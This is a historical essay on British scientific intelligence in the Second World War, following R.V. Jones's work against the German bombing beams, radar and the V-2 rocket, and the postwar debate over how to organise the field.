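Pilots already used radio beams to land in fog. The German version, made by the Lorenz company, had a transmitter that switched rapidly between two aerials pointing in slightly different directions, one sending dots and the other dashes. A pilot heard dots if he strayed to one side of the centre line and dashes if he strayed to the other. On the line, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes, so he heard a continuous note. A system called Knickebein, or "crooked leg", used the same principle at much longer range. The bomber flew along one beam and released its bombs where a second beam crossed it.

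Early in 1940 the British obtained a German document that mentioned a radio system for blind bombing, and in March prisoners began to use the name Knickebein. Engineers at Farnborough, the RAF's research establishment, found that the Lorenz landing receivers in crashed bombers were far more sensitive than landing required. On 12 June Group Captain Blandy, who headed the Y Service, the RAF's radio interception organisation, showed Jones a decrypted message that had puzzled his staff. According to HistoryNet, the message linked a Knickebein at Cleves, in western Germany, to a position near Retford in the English Midlands.

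The message also helped Jones work out the frequency. It came from the chief signals officer of Fliegerkorps IV, a formation whose bombers were all Heinkel 111s. If these aircraft could use Knickebein, their existing radio equipment had to be able to receive its signals. The British had already examined that equipment, so Jones could narrow the search to between 28 and 35 megahertz.

Lindemann raised a serious physical objection with Jones on 12 June. Waves this short travel nearly in straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. Retford is about 500 kilometres from Cleves, so a straight beam leaving Cleves horizontally would pass roughly 20 kilometres above it, far higher than any bomber could fly. On 13 June Jones showed him calculations by Thomas Eckersley of the Marconi Company, which suggested that the waves would bend enough. Lindemann withdrew the objection and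 wrote to Churchill, who had just become prime minister. On 14 June another prisoner confirmed that Knickebein was a bombing system.

Churchill called a meeting in the Cabinet Room on 21 June. Jones arrived nearly half an hour late and found that many people there had not understood the matter. When Churchill asked about a detail, Jones offered to tell the story from the beginning and spoke for twenty minutes. Tizard was strongly opposed, and someone asked why the Germans would need beams when British pilots managed without them. Jones recommended sending up an aircraft to look for the beams and then finding ways to disrupt them, and Churchill agreed.

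That afternoon, an authority on radio waves, whom Jones did not name in his lecture, insisted that the beam could not bend far enough to reach a bomber over England. He offered another explanation, but it did not fit the intelligence. Earlier flights had found nothing, and officers meeting under the RAF's director of signals were inclined to cancel the rest. According to the NSA's *Beams from Germany*, Jones said he would make sure the prime minister knew who had countermanded his orders. The flights went ahead, and an aircraft with an American radio receiver found two beams on the expected frequencies, with bearings pointing to Cleves and to Bredstedt in northern Germany. Jones dated the flight to the night of 21 June, but the NSA dates it to the next day.

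This was strong evidence because Jones had predicted both the frequencies and the place. Another empty search would have been much weaker evidence, since the Germans might not have been transmitting.

The British had started work on jammers before they found the beams. Early jammers, code-named Aspirin, sent extra dots that pilots could confuse with the real ones. This made the centre line hard to find, but it did not bend the beams, despite a popular story that later said so. When heavy night bombing of Britain began, enough jammers were ready to disrupt Knickebein, and Jones said that many bombs meant for London fell in open country.

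### The failure against X-Gerät

One specialist German unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used a more accurate system called X-Gerät ("X apparatus"). The bomber followed a main beam towards the target and passed through cross-beams on the way. The cross-beams were known distances apart, so the time taken to fly between them gave the aircraft's ground speed, and a clock could then release the bombs automatically.

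Jones's section identified the German beam system and worked out how it operated. The British built jammers, code-named Bromide, that transmitted on the right radio frequency. But the beam was also modulated with an audible tone, and someone had measured its frequency as 1,500 hertz when it was 2,000. The German equipment filtered out the jammers' tone, so the jamming had little effect.

The error was especially harmful because Kampfgruppe 100 had begun to drop incendiary bombs that marked targets for other aircraft, so jamming one small unit would have protected a city from a much larger force. The Germans first attacked a target in this way at Coventry, on 14 November 1940. British engineers discovered the mistake after examining the radio equipment of a Kampfgruppe 100 aircraft that crashed in England later that month, and the countermeasures were working by January 1941.

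That month Jones wrote a report on X-Gerät which incidentally showed that almost all the earlier jamming had failed. He later recalled in a lecture (Royal Air Force Historical Society, 1987) that the officers responsible for the countermeasures were so angry that they got the report temporarily withdrawn. Wilfrid Freeman, the vice-chief of the air staff, sent Jones a note calling the report "admirable". The episode is a good argument for letting intelligence staff judge whether countermeasures work, because the people who run them have a reason not to notice failure.

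A later version of X-Gerät used a tone too high for humans to hear. Jones's section had foreseen that the British would need to jam this tone as well, but the British didn't jam it during the first fortnight of the raids on historic English towns in the spring of 1942. Once they did, the proportion of bombs on target fell from about 50 per cent to 13 per cent, by Jones's figures.

### Y-Gerät and the value of an early clue

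Y-Gerät needed only one beam. A ground station sent a signal to the bomber, equipment on board sent it back, and the delay showed how far the bomber had flown. When the bomber reached the right distance, the station told the crew to drop their bombs.

Jones had several months' warning of this system. An intercepted message of June 1940 mentioned an installation called Wotan. His friend Frederick Norman, a scholar of German literature at Bletchley, told him that the god Wotan had one eye, which suggested a single beam. A code name is weak evidence, and Jones admitted that luck had helped him. The Oslo Report was better evidence because it described the method of measuring distance, though it did not mention beams. In November a decrypted message gave a single set of coordinates for a target in Dorset, which also fitted a system with one beam.

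The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* records that the British used the BBC's powerful transmitter in London to jam Y-Gerät's distance signals, and code-named the jamming equipment Benjamin. The first time the Germans relied on Y-Gerät to mark a target, they found it already jammed. The jamming did not end the night raids by itself, as the Luftwaffe was also moving most of its bombers east in May 1941 for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

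Jones's task was easier because the Germans had no scientific intelligence section. He had worried that they might appoint Carl Bosch, a friend from his student days and a gifted practical joker who knew Jones's weak points and could have planted misleading clues. They never did, so the section's record shows little about how well its methods would have worked against an opponent skilled in deception.

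### Bruneval and the search for German radar

During the Blitz, crashed bombers and their crews had supplied a steady flow of evidence. The German defences yielded much less because they remained under German control. Jones concentrated on radar because most British scientific effort was going into it and he expected the Germans to depend on it as heavily as the British did.

The Y Service had failed since July 1940 to detect Freya, the German early-warning radar. Its operators were used to listening for messages, and radar pulses carry none. In February 1941 one of Jones's officers took a receiver to the south coast and heard the signals. At almost the same time, a reconnaissance aircraft took the first low-level photograph of a German radar station.

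A second radar, Würzburg, was harder to find. Jones's section suspected that it controlled night fighters. They guessed that it would be too small to pick out on an ordinary aerial photograph, but that the Germans would put one beside a larger radar whose position was already known. They searched photographs of those sites and found a speck near Bruneval, on the French coast, so small that they had to compare several prints to make sure it was not dust.

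Before Jones had made an official request, a reconnaissance pilot, Tony Hill, heard about the speck and flew over to photograph it. His camera failed, but he went back the next day and took clear pictures of a dish about ten feet across. Jones hesitated to suggest a raid because men might be killed, but decided that capturing the equipment justified the risk. On 27 February 1942 British parachutists landed at Bruneval, where Flight Sergeant Charles Cox, a radio mechanic, dismantled the radar in the dark and under fire. British scientists found that it was better made than their own sets but had no protection against jamming.

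Jones's section had no pilots or parachutists, so it asked a precise question, predicted where the answer would be and persuaded other people to get it. It used the same approach to look for radar inland. Listening stations recorded German night-fighter pilots talking to their controllers and took bearings on the transmitters. SIS asked agents to look for radar in the areas this revealed, and aircraft then photographed the places they reported. One agent, whom Jones had asked to locate some searchlights, broke into a German commander's hut and took a map showing every searchlight and radar station across about half of Belgium.

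Late in 1942 Jones needed to confirm some details of the radar in German night fighters. A British crew offered their aircraft as a target and survived eleven attacks while their wounded operator, Harold Jordan, went on recording the signals. They then sent their most seriously wounded member down by parachute with the log, in case the aircraft crashed on landing. Jones claimed that by the end of the year his section had complete knowledge of the German night defences.

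### The dispute over Window

Window was the British name for strips of metal foil, cut to suit the wavelength of an enemy radar. A cloud of them produces so many echoes that the operator cannot pick out the aircraft. Jones suggested in 1937 that falling foil would have this effect, and the physicist Joan Curran later helped to develop Window, according to HistoryNet.

The RAF could have used Window well before it did. Bomber Command thought that anti-aircraft guns caused most of its losses, so it saw less need to jam the radar that guided night fighters. Others feared that using the foil would teach the Germans to drop it over Britain. In December 1942 Jones's section learned that the Germans already knew about Window and were afraid to use it. Jones concluded that the argument for secrecy no longer held.

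The discovery removed only part of the objection. If fear of retaliation was holding the Germans back, a British attack with Window would remove their reason for restraint. But the RAF was losing more bomber crews with every week of delay. Jones and his colleagues spent at least six months arguing over whether to use it, and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, took Jones along to put the final case to Churchill. Bombers first dropped Window over Hamburg in July 1943, with great success.

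By then Jones was campaigning for a particular countermeasure as well as describing the German defences. His critics complained that intelligence officers should not interfere in operations. This complaint had some merit, because someone who has argued for a countermeasure may find it harder to report that it has failed. Jones's record on this was good, however. He later criticised Bomber Command for using transmitters over Germany that put its own aircraft at risk, even though his reports embarrassed its commander.

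### Jones's principles and how well they held up

Jones wanted a small staff of very able people, partly because one person is more likely than two in different offices to connect a shadow on a photograph with a few words of a decrypted message. An intelligence organisation also depends on memory, so he wanted it to resemble "a single perfect human mind" as closely as possible.

Jones's small section missed things, however. The Germans fitted some night fighters with guns that fired upwards into bombers, and the British recognised the danger only after heavy losses. Jones had concentrated on radar and control systems, while a technical intelligence branch was responsible for aircraft guns. He compared the mistake to a game of doubles in which each player leaves the ball to the other. Poor contact between his section and its neighbours contributed to most of the failures he examined in his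 Royal Air Force Historical Society lecture.

Jones also said that he ran collection and collation in one section. That was true of the officers he sent out with receivers, but the codebreakers, photographic pilots, interrogators and Y Service all had their own commanders. His real advantage was that he could tell them directly what he needed and show them how their work fitted with everyone else's. The arrangement caused friction over responsibilities. Claude Daubeny, who took over the Air Ministry branch responsible for the Y Service, told Jones that both previous heads of the branch had tried to get him removed.

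Jones wanted as few people as possible between himself and those who used his work, and he thought intelligence staff should be independent of the commanders whose results they judged. In 1941 a secret agent reported that no bombs had fallen within miles of the Škoda works in Pilsen on a night when the RAF claimed to have hit it. Jones told Lindemann, who pressed for an investigation using photographs from the bombers. The investigation showed that only about a fifth of the bombs fell within five miles of their targets. A report sent up through Bomber Command would have had to pass the people it embarrassed. But going directly to Lindemann depended heavily on Jones's personal connection with him.

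Repeated disagreements like the one over Knickebein taught Jones that experts could know the best way to do a job without knowing how the Germans did it. In 1942, photographs showed two large radar dishes at each German night-fighter station, only one of them surrounded by searchlights. Jones concluded that the dish with the searchlights followed the British bomber and the other followed the German fighter. British radar experts replied that the second dish must be a spare, because combining measurements from two separate radars accurately enough would be extremely difficult. As Jones explained in 1956, they were right about the difficulty, but German engineers had built their equipment accurately enough to overcome it.

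The clearest support for his rule comes from a case where the experts had the final say. Britain received reports of a German nerve gas in 1940 but failed to recognise what it was. Specialists at Porton, the British chemical warfare establishment, were responsible for assessing German chemical weapons, and Jones suspected that they judged the reports by what Porton had managed to make. But he had an interest in blaming an outside body, and there is no way to know whether his own section would have done better.

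Scientists inside intelligence made similar mistakes. Jones's section wrongly concluded that German flying bombs had rocket motors burning hydrogen peroxide with another chemical. The evidence fitted this conclusion, because the fuel store at each launching site had two separate halves and could hold enough peroxide for twenty flights to London. But the Germans used those chemicals only to launch the bombs, which arrived at the sites with their tanks already full of ordinary fuel. The mistake did not affect the British response.

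Jones compared his section to a watchdog that must bark neither too early nor too late. He advised looking for more facts and warning only once the danger was clear. He thought another section had broken this rule over the German long-range rocket. The rule worked well for Y-Gerät, where he had months to fill in the details, but it would be harder to follow in peacetime, when evidence is scarcer.

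Jones felt a strong duty to the people who risked their lives for information. The only reward many of them could receive was to see their information acted on, and seeing no action deeply discouraged them. André Mathy, a Belgian doctor who spied on German radar, asked London for any reaction to his group's work because they had been "working so long in the dark". The Germans executed him in 1944. Jones blamed such silence on the usual separation of collectors from collators, because officers who never met their sources felt less responsible for them. His loyalty to sources was also one reason he fought so hard over Window. That loyalty is admirable, but it adds to the danger of growing too close to a source, which Jones conceded.

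### What the archives correct

Most of this history comes from Jones, who told it well and often. In his 2013 University of Exeter thesis, Goodchild compared the published accounts of the beams, Bruneval, the radar war and the German V-weapons with Jones's papers, those of his colleagues and other documents from the time. He expanded the thesis into a book, *A Most Enigmatic War* (Goodchild, 2017), which argues that scientific intelligence was the achievement of many more people and organisations than readers of Jones would suppose. He also thinks it mattered more to twentieth-century history than historians have allowed.

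The main correction to Jones's version is that others deserve more credit. *A Most Enigmatic War*, Weaver's review of the book for the RAF's *Air Power Review*, identifies groups whose work Jones leaves in the background, including the Y Service, the prisoner interrogators, and the Telecommunications Research Establishment, which developed British radar. In the Knickebein case, other people found most of the evidence. Interrogators heard the name from prisoners, staff at Farnborough noticed the sensitive receiver, and the Y Service supplied the message. Jones put the pieces together, which was difficult and important.

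The Y Service is a good check, because much of its work had little to do with Jones. Diane Putney, an American air force historian writing in the Royal Air Force Historical Society volume, describes how Y Service stations overheard German fighter pilots and passed the information to American fighter controllers while American bombers were still in the air. The head of American air intelligence in Europe called this material "a major source of air intelligence". Yet Putney found that writers had paid it far less attention than the Bletchley decrypts.

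Jones was more generous in some of his later accounts. In his 1986 lecture he praised Denys Felkin, the chief interrogator, and credited Farnborough with settling the question of the Lorenz receiver. When a judge examined a dispute over the size of the German bomber force in the winter of 1940, Jones told him that the Y Service's records of aircraft call signs were by far the most reliable evidence, and the inquiry cut the official estimate by a quarter. So the people Goodchild wants to restore to the story do appear in parts of Jones's testimony, though mostly in supporting roles.

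Documents have also confirmed some of what Jones remembered. The Admiralty minute refusing him an assistant exists, though it sounds invented. Pierre Julitte, a French prisoner at Buchenwald, claimed that he and his comrades had smuggled out a message asking the Allies to bomb the factory where they were making parts for V-weapons. Jones doubted this because the standard histories mentioned no such raid, until RAF records showed that 128 American bombers had attacked a factory there on 24 August 1944. He thought historians needed both documents and memories, since either could mislead on its own.

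Weaver also criticises Goodchild. She finds him ambivalent about Jones, whom he calls "egotistical" while acknowledging his importance, and thinks his conclusions are rather narrow because he covers only the events in which Jones took part. A study based on one man's memoir cannot easily show what the other sections achieved without him.

Goodchild criticises Jones but largely agrees with him on organisation. Both think scientific intelligence belongs at the centre of the intelligence community, not in separate sections under each service. The evidence for a central body is stronger than the evidence that it should be tiny, because Jones could keep his staff small only while hundreds of people in other branches monitored radio signals, questioned prisoners and studied photographs.

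## The dispute over the German rocket, 1943 to 1944

In early 1943 a growing number of reports suggested that Germany was developing a rocket that could reach London. Jones's section, the War Office's intelligence staff, a special inquiry under the junior minister Duncan Sandys, and Churchill's scientific adviser Lindemann all considered much the same evidence, but disagreed about whether the rocket existed and what to do about it. For over a year, most of those who believed in it thought it was several times heavier than it was.

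The real weapon was the A-4, which German propaganda later named the V-2. Perring (2019), an account by a deputy director at Farnborough, gives its length as about 46 feet and its launch weight as 12.5 tons. More than two-thirds of that weight was fuel, and the warhead weighed nearly a ton. The German army planned the rocket in 1936 and first flew it successfully on 3 October 1942. Its range eventually reached a little over 200 miles.

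### The first reports and the Sandys inquiry

In December 1942 a telegram from Stockholm reported that a Danish engineer had overheard a Berlin professor discussing a rocket that could carry five tons of explosive 200 kilometres. Further reports pointed to Peenemünde, which the Oslo Report had mentioned in 1939. In March 1943 the British eavesdropped on two captured German generals talking about large rockets. One of the generals had visited a test site.

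Other evidence was much worse. A prisoner who had given good information on other weapons described a rocket of 120 tons with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons. The Joint Intelligence Committee thought he was "a case of morbid genius close to insanity by ordinary standards," as quoted in Hunt's *Lost In Space*.

Jones told a few senior officers that he was investigating and otherwise kept collecting facts, following his rule against raising the alarm too early. The War Office's intelligence staff thought the danger too serious to keep to themselves and reported it to General Archibald Nye, the army's vice-chief. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, calls both views legitimate.

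Nye consulted two government scientists, Charles Ellis and Alwyn Crow, who ran British rocket development. On 11 April he circulated a paper describing a rocket 95 feet long that weighed about nine and a half tons and needed a launcher a hundred yards long. The length was double the true figure, but the weight was more accurate than in any main report of the next sixteen months.

The Cabinet's secretariat suggested putting one person in charge who could give the subject enough time. The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, agreed and recommended Sandys, a former artillery officer who was a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply. Jones complained in his memoir that the Chiefs seemed to have forgotten they already had a scientific intelligence section.

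Sandys reported on 14 May that the rocket probably existed. He suggested, with reservations, that it might weigh 70 tons and carry a warhead of up to ten tons. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that one such warhead might kill 600 people, basing this on a bomb a quarter of that size that had killed 80 people in a London suburb in 1941. If a rocket fell on London every hour for a month, the deaths could in theory reach 108,000. The V-2 campaign eventually killed about 2,750 people in Britain.

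### How the rocket came to weigh 80 tons

Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. A rocket that is two-thirds fuel weighs three times as much full as empty, so it can reach about 1.1 times its exhaust speed. If a third of it is fuel, the ratio falls to 1.5 and it reaches only 0.4 times its exhaust speed. A long-range rocket therefore has to be mostly fuel, with as little structure as possible.

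British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside the casing that held it, so the whole casing had to be strong enough to withstand the pressure and was therefore heavy. Experts who assumed the German rocket had a similar casing concluded that it could reach the reported range only if it was enormous or had several stages. The Germans kept alcohol and liquid oxygen in light tanks and pumped them into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber and the parts feeding it had to withstand high pressure.

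In June, photographs of Peenemünde showed objects that looked about 38 feet long and seven feet across. A cylinder of that size has a volume of about 41 cubic metres and would hold about 66 tonnes of cordite, which weighs roughly 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre. A pointed nose would reduce the total weight and a steel casing would increase it. The body was actually five and a half feet across, and because volume grows with the square of the width, this error added about 60 per cent to the volume. The actual rocket burned only about nine tons of alcohol and oxygen.

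Nobody had yet proved that the fuel was cordite. One prisoner had said it was alcohol but had not mentioned liquid oxygen. Investigators had no particular reason to believe him over the others. Some agents had reported warheads of five or ten tons, which seemed to fit a very heavy rocket.

| Date | Estimate by | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | Nye's paper | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
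| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | Up to 10 tons |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones | 40–80 tons | Not given in the summary |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| November 1943 | Scientists meeting under Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production | 60–70 tons judged possible | 10 tons |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | Not given | 3–7 tons |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | About 12 tons | About 1 ton |
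| | *Actual rocket* | *12.5 tons* | *Nearly 1 ton* |

In his 1947 lecture, *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones contrasted the experts' estimate that the rocket weighed 80 tons with his own section's prediction of 12. He left out his report of June 1943, which gave a range of 40 to 80 tons and survives in the National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943). His section was the first to get the weight right, but only four weeks before the first rocket fell on London.

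The overestimated weight also misled people about how the Germans would launch the rocket. In late August 1943, Duncan Sandys reasoned that such a heavy rocket would probably need firing sites with a railway and a turntable (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*). In fact an empty V-2 weighed about four tons, so the Germans could move it by road and fire it from a simple platform.

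### The meeting of 29 June and the petrol coupons

By June the two investigations were barely cooperating. On the 18th Jones found a rocket that Sandys's interpreter had missed in a photograph. Lindemann told him to inform Sandys, and Jones did so, hoping for a discussion. As Cummings recounts from the memoir, the interpreter then issued an addendum that mentioned the object but not who had found it.

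Churchill brought everyone together on 29 June at the Defence Committee, where ministers and service chiefs decided on operations. Sandys wanted a heavy attack on Peenemünde as soon as the nights were long enough. Lindemann thought the rocket was a hoax to hide something else, possibly a pilotless aircraft. He doubted that the Germans would put so much effort into such an unwieldy weapon, and he found it suspicious that they had left the rockets in the open without camouflage.

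This was a reasonable objection to a rocket of 60 to 100 tons. It cast doubt on the estimated size and the assumed fuel, but Lindemann took it as evidence against the rocket's existence.

Sandys answered that a successful hoax would probably lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, so the Germans would stage one there only if they could do without the site. Jones had evidence that they could not. A junior clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent the air force's experimental stations a circular about how to apply for petrol coupons. The addresses seemed to be listed in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above stations that the British already knew were important. The circular was unlikely to be part of a hoax, because the clerk could hardly have expected Jones to read it.

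The circular was good evidence because nobody would think of faking it, but it did not show that the rocket was real. It concerned only the Luftwaffe's part of Peenemünde, where the flying bomb was under development. The army built the rocket at a separate establishment next door, and Hunt says the RAF did not know there were two. The argument still held, because inviting an attack on one would have endangered both.

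Jones told the meeting that the case for the rocket was stronger than his case for the beams had been in 1940. He was there partly because Lindemann had urged Churchill to hear him, even though Lindemann knew that Jones disagreed with him. The committee approved the raid and asked Sandys to investigate pilotless aircraft as well, with Jones's help.

### The raid and how much delay it caused

On the night of 17 August, Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft to Peenemünde and lost 40. One aim was to kill the rocket engineers, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2020). The bombs killed Walter Thiel, who was in charge of the rocket's engine, but most of the dead were forced labourers, because some of the first target markers fell near their camp. The official history gives the death toll as 735. Some of the foreign workers had been sending Britain information, and Jones's section received no more reports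 from them.

Estimates of the delay by those involved ranged from four weeks to six months. Searby, who directed the bombers over the target, put it at six months, and Bomber Command put it at four to six months. Walter Dornberger, who ran the rocket programme, thought it was only four to six weeks. Jones claimed "several valuable months" in 1947 and at least two months in his memoir. Searby and Dornberger both had reputations at stake, so neither is a neutral witness.

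Historians mostly agree that the bombing caused a modest delay. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, the official historians of the bomber offensive, thought the attacks on Peenemünde and related sites might have delayed the Germans by two months. They treated Dornberger's lower figure as anecdotal. The Smithsonian, in a text on Google Arts & Culture, calls the Peenemünde raid "only a partial success". The economic historian Adam Tooze rates it much more highly because moving production took a huge effort.

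The best-documented result is that the Germans gave up their plan to assemble rockets at three factories, including one at Peenemünde, and concentrated the work underground near Nordhausen. Hunt reports estimates that between 15,000 and 25,000 slave workers died there. The Germans also moved most test flights to Blizna in Poland.

The raid's effect on the date of the first attack is harder to measure, because the rocket did not yet work reliably. By mid-March 1944 the Germans had tried to launch 57 rockets from Blizna. Only 26 left the ground, and of those, four reached the target area and most of the rest broke up in the air. A two-month delay in production would have made little difference while engineers were still looking for the fault. The raid could have delayed the attack on London significantly only if the move to Poland and the loss of Thiel slowed that search.

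### The warning about the flying bomb

At the end of August Jones returned from a short holiday to several new reports. A small pilotless aircraft had crashed on a Baltic island. Jeannie Rousseau, a French agent who worked as a translator for the Germans, had sent a detailed account of plans to bombard British cities. On 7 September a decrypted message mentioned a device called FZG 76 and a ground organisation to operate it.

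Lindemann had predicted a pilotless aircraft in June, but he now insisted that FZG 76 was a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The initials stood for "anti-aircraft target apparatus", a German cover name. Jones suspected that Lindemann resisted any evidence that Britain would have to defend itself again because he was so committed to bombing Germany.

The Air Ministry took over this part of Sandys's inquiry in early September. On 14 September Jones warned that the Germans were preparing to attack England with pilotless aircraft, and on 25 September he warned that these might well arrive before the rockets. He had guessed in the spring that the Germans would use their best radar operators to track test flights, and had asked Bletchley to watch for them. That autumn the British found these operators on the Baltic coast, reporting the positions of flying bombs in flight. By 23 December Jones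 could estimate the flying bomb's accuracy and its planned rate of fire.

The first flying bombs reached England on 13 June 1944. American engineers had used Jones's details of the bombs to design new fuses and gun-aiming equipment, which were barely ready in time even with seven or eight months' notice.

Jones's practice of waiting for the details suited the flying bomb much better than the V-2 rocket. Early knowledge of the flying bomb was especially valuable because guns and fighters could shoot it down if their crews knew its speed and height. Nothing could stop a V-2 in flight, so the main countermeasure was to bomb the places where the Germans made, stored or launched it. A precise description of the rocket could still help ministers judge how much damage it would do.

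### Too many committees

Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at the Asiatic Petroleum Company, visited the United States in the late summer of 1943. He saw liquid fuels suitable for rockets and learned how to pump them into the engine instead of forcing them in with heavy bottles of compressed air. Within days of returning to Britain, he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket. Ellis said this "completely altered the picture".

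Ten of the eleven members of a British scientific committee now agreed that a single-stage rocket of the size in the photographs could reach London, but they thought it might carry as much as 15 tons over 130 miles. Lubbock had weakened Lindemann's case by showing that the rocket was feasible, but the weight estimates remained far too high. The experts still insisted that such a rocket would need a giant mortar or a separate first stage to launch it. Photographic interpreters spent months looking for mortars, although the rocket's wide fins would hardly have fitted inside one.

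In November the Chiefs of Staff decided that the special inquiry had served its purpose. They gave the Air Ministry responsibility for both weapons, under Norman Bottomley, the deputy chief of the air staff. The Joint Intelligence Committee wanted Jones to hand over raw information to a new committee that would meet every afternoon. Jones wrote to its chairman that he would continue his own investigation regardless, and got no reply.

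When the flying bombs began to fall in June 1944, Sandys returned as chairman of a War Cabinet committee code-named Crossbow. On 18 July Churchill demanded to know why Jones had not told Lindemann what he had discovered about the launching site. Jones replied that he had made the discovery only the night before and had attended seven committee meetings since. A week later Churchill allowed him to miss any committee he thought a waste of time.

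Sandys, who had meanwhile asked Ellis to lead another independent study, warned on 24 July that an attack might be imminent. Jones disagreed because his section would have noticed launching troops moving west. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history, confirms that they had not moved. At the end of July, when a senior air intelligence officer planned to give responsibility for rocket intelligence to someone else, Jones carried a letter of resignation. He decided to stay because he feared what would happen if he stopped watching the rocket.

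### The evidence that corrected the weight

On 13 June a test rocket from Peenemünde went off course and crashed in Sweden. Two British officers inspected the wreckage and found signs that the rocket burned its fuel with liquid oxygen. They also found elaborate radio controls, which at first misled the British into thinking the warhead was large, because nobody expected the Germans to spend so much on a small one. The controls were special equipment for that test.

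Prisoners and documents captured in Normandy showed that the Germans would launch the rocket from flat platforms set into roads. In a photograph of Blizna, Jones found a rocket and a plain square of concrete, with no sign of a mortar. The Polish resistance collected fragments of test rockets. One of its leaders cycled about 200 miles with some of them to meet an Allied aircraft, and reached Britain on 28 July.

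Jones still had a large file of contradictory reports. Many were of little use because investigators had told agents and interrogators what to look for, and the reports repeated those ideas as if they were new evidence. He kept only the reports that mentioned liquid fuel, because their sources had got at least one important fact right. Five remained, and all suggested a much lighter rocket.

Five is a small number, and an informant could be right about the fuel and wrong about the weight. But most people at the time would have guessed cordite, so a source who mentioned liquid fuel was more likely to have spoken to someone who knew. On 10 August Jones told the Crossbow committee that he estimated the rocket weighed about 12 tons and carried a one-ton warhead, and most members did not believe him. Farnborough soon confirmed his estimate by reconstructing the rocket that had crashed in Sweden.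 *The Blue Streak Weapon*, a history of a later British missile, credits Farnborough with answering the government's main questions about range and warhead.

By late August the British had an accurate description of the rocket, including its range. But because Allied armies were overrunning the expected launching areas in France and Belgium, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff wrongly declared on 6 September that London need no longer expect rockets. An intelligence officer at the headquarters of Britain's air defences objected that the Germans could still reach the city from western Holland.

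On 7 September Sandys told the press that the battle of London was over. The next evening a rocket fired from near The Hague fell on Chiswick and killed three people. The government let people think that a gas main had exploded. Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, attributes the silence more to embarrassment than to security.

### Whether the special inquiry was a mistake

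Jones thought the alarm of April 1943 came too early, because nobody yet knew enough to take countermeasures. The raid on Peenemünde is a strong argument against him. The government could justify the raid knowing only that the Germans were probably building a rocket there and that the place was important, without knowing the rocket's weight. Jones recommended the raid on 26 June, when his own estimate of the weight was still far too high.

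Jones's complaint about divided responsibility is much stronger. Sandys's staff tried to keep information from him, and he blamed their poor briefing of agents for many of the misleading reports he later had to discard. But a single investigation under Jones might well have overestimated the weight too, because Britain had done so little work on liquid-fuelled rockets.

The official history gives the best defence of Sandys. It argues that a scientific intelligence officer should have led the inquiry if the aim was to find out exactly what the Germans were building, but that a minister with wide powers was a good choice if the aim was to establish that there was a threat and prepare for the worst. Sandys took the second view, and every countermeasure he recommended in his first report eventually went ahead. His case for bombing a large construction at Watten, near Calais, was also careful.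 Engineers had concluded that the site would handle heavy objects and large quantities of liquid, and it turned out to be a rocket site. In the same report he advised against attacking another suspicious site because the evidence was too weak.

Without Sandys, Jones would probably have had trouble getting the raid approved. In 1940 and 1941 he had reached Churchill through Lindemann, who was now the leading sceptic. To his credit, Lindemann got Jones a hearing, but an organisation could not count on a sceptic to do that. Sandys could take the case to ministers without Lindemann's agreement.

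The inquiry's early alarm also had drawbacks. By the autumn of 1943 officials had plans to move 100,000 people out of London, and in July 1944 Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, wanted to evacuate a million. Hunt thinks that bombing supposed launching sites in France barely hindered the V-2, which the Germans fired from mobile equipment. Sandys was most useful in the summer of 1943, when ministers had to decide whether to act. By the summer of 1944 his committees were mainly competing with Jones to describe the rocket, and they did it less well.

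Jones argued his side in an epilogue to his final report on the rocket, warning against relying on technical experts to interpret intelligence. Sandys complained, and Portal, the head of the RAF, withdrew all forty copies. Jones believed the withdrawal made everyone who had received a copy read it in full.

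## How Britain reorganised scientific intelligence after 1945

In 1945 Britain had to decide what to do with Jones's section, which belonged to the Air Ministry but had studied weapons that concerned all three services. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who had sat on the Tizard Committee, led a review that recommended dividing the work among the army, navy and air force and linking the parts through committees. Jones resigned over the plan in 1946. Over the next eighteen years the government undid most of the division.

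### Blackett's plan and the case for it

The navy's intelligence division started the review by asking the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) for a special committee on peacetime arrangements, chaired by Blackett. The JIC was already thinking about the subject. In January 1945 it had received a report, "The Intelligence Machine", which Schaefer (2011) presents as the first serious British attempt to treat intelligence as a single system.

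Blackett recommended that each service ministry have its own scientific and technical intelligence sections, that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) have further sections, and that nobody be in charge of them all. According to the National Archives' *Communications and Intelligence Records*, civilians staffed the scientific sections and military officers staffed the technical ones. The heads of the sections formed a Joint Scientific Intelligence Committee and a Joint Technical Intelligence Committee, which in practice met as one body.

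There was a good case for attaching scientists to the individual armed services in peacetime. A scientist who works for the naval staff soon learns which facts about a foreign submarine would change the design of a British ship. Blackett had worked this way during the war, doing operational research beside the officers who would use his results.

The services were also more likely to fund and listen to their own sections. The Admiralty had blocked Jones's plan for a central organisation in 1939, and the army's intelligence branch had no scientist until well into the war. Another central section might have met the same resistance.

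Blackett's plan also made the work less dependent on one person. Jones had pointed out in 1940 that nobody could replace him if a bomb hit him. Blackett also wanted the scientific and technical sections to share a building. Poor contact with the technical branch had contributed to the failure of Jones's section over the upward-firing German guns. Committees are slow, but speed mattered less in peacetime, when nobody had to identify the Luftwaffe's target before nightfall.

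### Jones's objections

Jones's 1939 plan had also given each service its own section, but under a central one. His main disagreement with Blackett was therefore about whether anyone should be in charge. Jones argued that scientific intelligence could not be divided by service, because an enemy air force might develop a weapon to use against British ships. Blackett accepted this point, so he wanted all the sections housed together.

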